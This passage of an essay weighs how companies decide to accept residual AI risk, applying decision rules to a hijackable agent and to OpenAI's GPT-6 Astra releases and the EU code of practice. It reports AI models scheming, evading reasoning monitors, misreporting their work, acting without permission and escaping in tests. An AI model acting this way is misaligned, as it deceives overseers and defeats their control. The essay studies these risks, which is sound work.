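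The paper illustrates the process with a model that might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The training data is too large for the developer to remove everything relevant, so the developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. That training is imperfect, so the developer adds another method, deliberative alignment. The risk owner may then accept the risk that training on human feedback has made the model more sycophantic (too ready to agree with its users).

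Strangely, the example ends with sycophancy, a side effect of one of the controls. It doesn't estimate how much of the weapons risk remains, and the owner never explicitly accepts what remains. Elsewhere the paper cites a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, who used deliberative alignment to cut a model's rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggests that the developer may be accepting the remainder. A risk owner would need to know more, because a rate of bad behaviour in tests doesn't show how often that behaviour would cause harm in use, or how much harm it would cause.

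Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment. In effect, the developer argues that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft manufacturers test their engines, but the case for an engine's safety also depends on decisions engineers made throughout its design.

Ryan Greenblatt, whom the paper quotes, doubts that safety cases are useful and thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence. Engineers similarly worry about "paper safety", where a document only confirms a decision that managers have already made. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence from the start of development. Early evidence helps only if it can still change the decision, so the risk owner should see it before the company announces a launch date.

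### Two systems with the same average loss

A risk owner also needs a rule for deciding whether to accept a residual risk. Suppose the company has an old mailing system that sends exactly 595 letters containing customers' details to the wrong address every year. Its average annual loss is the same as the agent's, but the agent loses nothing in 99 years out of 100.

| Rule | Mailing system | Agent | Does it separate them? |
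|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $29,750 a year | $29,750 a year | No |
| Loss weighted by the company's wealth | $29,750 a year | About $58,500 a year | Yes |
| Tolerability line, limit falls in proportion to the loss | Passes | Passes | No |
| Tolerability line, limit falls with the square of the loss | Passes | Fails | Yes |
| "As low as reasonably practicable", same factor for every risk | Same spending per record saved | Same spending per record saved | No |
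| "As low as reasonably practicable", higher factor for severe risks | Less spending per record saved | More spending per record saved | Yes |
| Worst outcome only | 595 records | 1,000,000 records | Yes |

Expected loss can't separate the two systems, because the example gives them the same average. A company can correct for this by giving more weight to losses that take a larger share of its wealth. A common method is to average the logarithm of what the company has left. If it has $60 million, the certain yearly loss c that would be as bad as running the agent satisfies, in millions of dollars,

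ln(60 − c) = 0.99 ln 60 + 0.0095 ln 59.5 + 0.0005 ln 10

where the terms on the right are for a year without a hijack, a hijack that the segmentation contains, and a total loss. This gives c ≈ 0.0585, or about $58,500. The company should therefore pay up to twice as much to be rid of the agent's risk as it would to be rid of the mailing errors. This is also why insurance can be worth more than the losses it covers. For a company with $10 billion, the two systems would differ by less than $100 a year.

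### A line that falls as the harm grows

The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three regions: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats the risk of an accident at a major industrial site as intolerable if the accident could kill 50 people or more and its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

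The limit comes from a real decision. Parliament discussed reports on the risk from a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and after improvements ministers judged that risk just tolerable. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam, so nobody should convert it into customer records. The company has to draw its own line, for example

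F(N) ≤ C ÷ Nᵃ

where F(N) is the frequency of losing at least N records in a year, C sets the height of the line and a sets how steeply it falls. Suppose the company will tolerate losing 1,000 or more records once a year. The mailing system passes whatever the slope, because it never loses that many.

If a is 1, the company will tolerate losing a million records once in 1,000 years, and the agent is within that limit because its probability of such a loss is 1 in 2,000 per year. If a is 2, the company will tolerate that loss only once in a million years, and the agent's probability is 500 times the limit.

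Setting a lower frequency limit for larger losses is therefore not enough to separate the systems. When a is 1, the limit falls in proportion as the loss grows, so one loss of a million records counts the same as a thousand losses of 1,000, as it does in expected loss. The limit has to fall faster than that for one large loss to count as worse than many small ones with the same total. How much faster has to be decided by a value judgement because it can't be calculated.

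### As low as reasonably practicable

Between the unacceptable and the broadly acceptable regions, HSE expects companies to keep residual risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The courts have given little guidance on what this means. According to HSE, the key case is *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which concerned whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The Court of Appeal held that one must weigh the risk against the measures needed to eliminate it.

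Under this principle, a company may refuse a safety measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In symbols, it must adopt the measure when

cost ≤ k × reduction in expected loss

where k is greater than 1. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis sets k at 1.

Suppose the company could halve the rate at which the agent's segmentation fails. This would save about 248 records a year on average, worth roughly $12,400. If the work costs $30,000 a year, ordinary cost-benefit analysis rejects it. With a k of 3, the company has to do it, because three times the benefit is about $37,100. (The 3 is only an illustration.)

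If k were the same for every risk, a measure that prevented 248 misdirected letters a year would have to pass the same test, so the rule wouldn't distinguish the agent from the mailing system. HSE in effect uses a larger k for some risks than for others. It requires more stringent measures as uncertainty grows and when the harm could be irreversible, and it puts a higher value on preventing deaths from risks people are strongly averse to.

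ALARP is useful to a risk owner because it directs attention to the available measures. It requires the company to ask what deleting the 900,000 unneeded records would cost, which a company that simply declares $29,750 a year acceptable may never do. Deletion would reduce the expected loss by 450 records a year, so with a k of 3 the company would have to spend up to $67,500 a year on it.

Feakins and colleagues also propose ALARP for the harder case of AI models that might cause an existential catastrophe. The severity of such a catastrophe seems infinite, so the risk does too, even if the probability is negligible. They think ALARP helps because it lets an owner stop once the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is doubtful, because if the loss is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth an infinite amount, and no cost can be disproportionate.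 To use ALARP, the owner must first put a finite value on the catastrophe or choose a probability at which to stop.

### The case against worst-case reasoning

The last rule in the table is based only on the largest possible loss. HSE accepts something like it for a few hazards, whose consequences society regards as "too extreme, however small the likelihood". As a general rule, it gives absurd results. It ranks the mailing system above the agent, but it would do the same for a system that lost 900,000 records every year.

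In *Worst-Case Thinking*, Schneier (2010) objects to people who imagine the worst outcome and then act as if it were certain. He argues that they do only half of a cost-benefit analysis, because they leave out both the probability of the harm and the benefits of going ahead. He adds that they assume what they should prove, because they expect anyone who proposes an action to show that the worst outcome is impossible. Nobody can show this for an agent with access to valuable data, so requiring such proof would forbid all such agents, including those that prevent more harm than they cause.

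Schneier argues that people can use the worst case to support either side of a decision. A nuclear power station might melt down, but without it the country might run short of power and collapse into anarchy. Likewise, if the company rejects the agent because it could leak a million records, clerks will have to do the work, and a clerk with access to the database could also copy a million records.

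He adds that worst-case thinking rewards ignorance, because the less people know about a danger, the more freely they can imagine it. HSE is similarly concerned that decisions based on worst cases with little resemblance to reality can alarm the public and achieve safety at a disproportionate cost.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a related argument in *Laws of Fear* (2005) about the precautionary principle, which Schneier regards as the origin of worst-case thinking. Under the strong form of the principle, people should avoid anything that might cause serious harm until someone has shown it is safe. Sunstein objects that doing nothing may also cause serious harm, so the principle rules out every option, including the inaction it seems to recommend.

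These arguments are convincing against a rule that ignores probability altogether. They don't show that average loss is enough.

### Losses that a company can't survive

Averages are a good guide when good years can pay for bad ones. A company that a single loss would bankrupt has no later years in which to recover. If it runs 50 agents for 20 years, and each has an independent 1 in 2,000 chance a year of losing a million records, the chance of at least one such loss is

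1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The company should therefore limit the total chance of ruin. To keep it below 1% over the 20 years, each agent's yearly chance of a total loss has to be below about 1 in 100,000.

This reply to Schneier still uses probability, so it doesn't assume that the worst will happen or require proof that a disaster is impossible. But a company can rarely show that a failure is as rare as 1 in 100,000, and the chance that its analysis is wrong may be greater than the chance it calculated for the failure. When the loss would be ruinous and the probability is that uncertain, it is reasonable to focus on the size of the loss. Deleting data reduces the largest possible loss even if the probability estimate is wrong.

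HSE takes a similar view, and accepts that uncertainty may sometimes require focusing more on consequences than on likelihood. Sunstein also makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. In those cases, he supports precautions against the worst case, as long as people take the downsides of the precautions into account.

Like the agent, the mailing system can cause irreversible harm, because nobody can recall a misdirected letter once a stranger has read it. The important difference is that the company survives 595 misdirected letters. Irreversible harm can also be a reason to deploy an agent. If a hospital rejects one that would have caught fatal prescribing errors, patients die from those errors.

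### OpenAI's decisions about Astra

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests the model found such flaws in a browser and the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them.

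The threshold describes what the model can do, not how likely anyone is to misuse it, so it resembles a worst-case rule. But OpenAI treated the threshold as a reason for stronger safeguards instead of a ban, and released the model in September with restrictions. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), describes a rollout that began with a limited set of organisations. Axios reported the same month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

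Limiting who can use a capability makes misuse less likely, but an attacker can still take over a trusted user's account. InfoQ reports that Astra's system card also describes a substantial decline in one of the controls, people's ability to monitor the model by reading its written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on monitorability that includes tests in which the model tries to evade a monitor. Publishing this lets outsiders see some of the risk that OpenAI accepted.

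OpenAI made the opposite decision about the next version. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release the model in October but announced on September 28 that it would not. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing demanding tasks without help, but it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with work without asking permission. OpenAI also found that it sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

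Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from lazily giving up at obstacles. GPT-6.1 had improved on laziness but "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and honesty. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying OpenAI has an "extremely high bar" for shipping models to users.

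That higher bar for release protects customers, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests. If the company shelves a release, it still has to decide separately whether to keep running the model internally, and internal use needs its own risk owner.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had recently resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. If that cut-off holds, it is a hard limit that addresses the kind of escape seen in the summer's incidents. But it applies to training, and customers' agents often need the internet.

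According to the system card quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model, GPT-6.2, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, and it showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. It again met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it was the first model OpenAI had released to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI applied what it calls its strongest safeguards yet.

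Leaving out obstacles sounds close to one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 off the market. GPT-6.2 may well have been much better than GPT-6.1 on this, since the published comparison is with GPT-6. But Jain's explanation in September didn't give a numerical threshold, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the new model met the threshold or OpenAI lowered it. A risk owner who writes down the threshold before seeing the results avoids this doubt.

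### The EU's code of practice

The European Union has a voluntary code that requires developers who sign it to write down their criteria. The European Commission released it in July 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most capable models. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces the text. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act, although following it isn't conclusive evidence that they comply.

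The safety chapter covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. For each systemic risk, the developer must define measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, and explain how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so a developer whose model reaches the top tier has to add a higher one.

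The code requires the decision to include a safety margin. In the version that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, this margin allows for tests that didn't bring out all of a model's capabilities, later improvements in those capabilities, and people who get around the safeguards. The developer may not proceed until the risk is acceptable. It can withhold or recall the model, restrict its use, or add safeguards, and must then reassess the risk. One safeguard in the code is giving vetted users access first, much as OpenAI did with Astra.

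The code doesn't specify which of the decision rules in the table to use. A signatory has to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but it may express the result as a risk matrix, despite the problems with matrices, or as a probability distribution. Signatories also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so two developers could follow the code carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

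The code does require a better record than most. Before putting a model on the market, the developer has to send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision, describes how it made the decision, and states whether outsiders influenced it. Signatories also have to assign responsibility for managing these risks throughout the organisation, which comes close to naming risk owners. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

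The report must also list the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification. The code applies to companies that develop models, but a company that only uses an agent could copy this requirement with very little effort. Its acceptance of the agent with a million records might lapse if anyone widens the agent's access, if a test shows that the segmentation fails in more than 5% of hijacks, or if the supplier replaces the underlying model with a more capable one. The last condition would have made AISI reconsider its agents' internet access before July.
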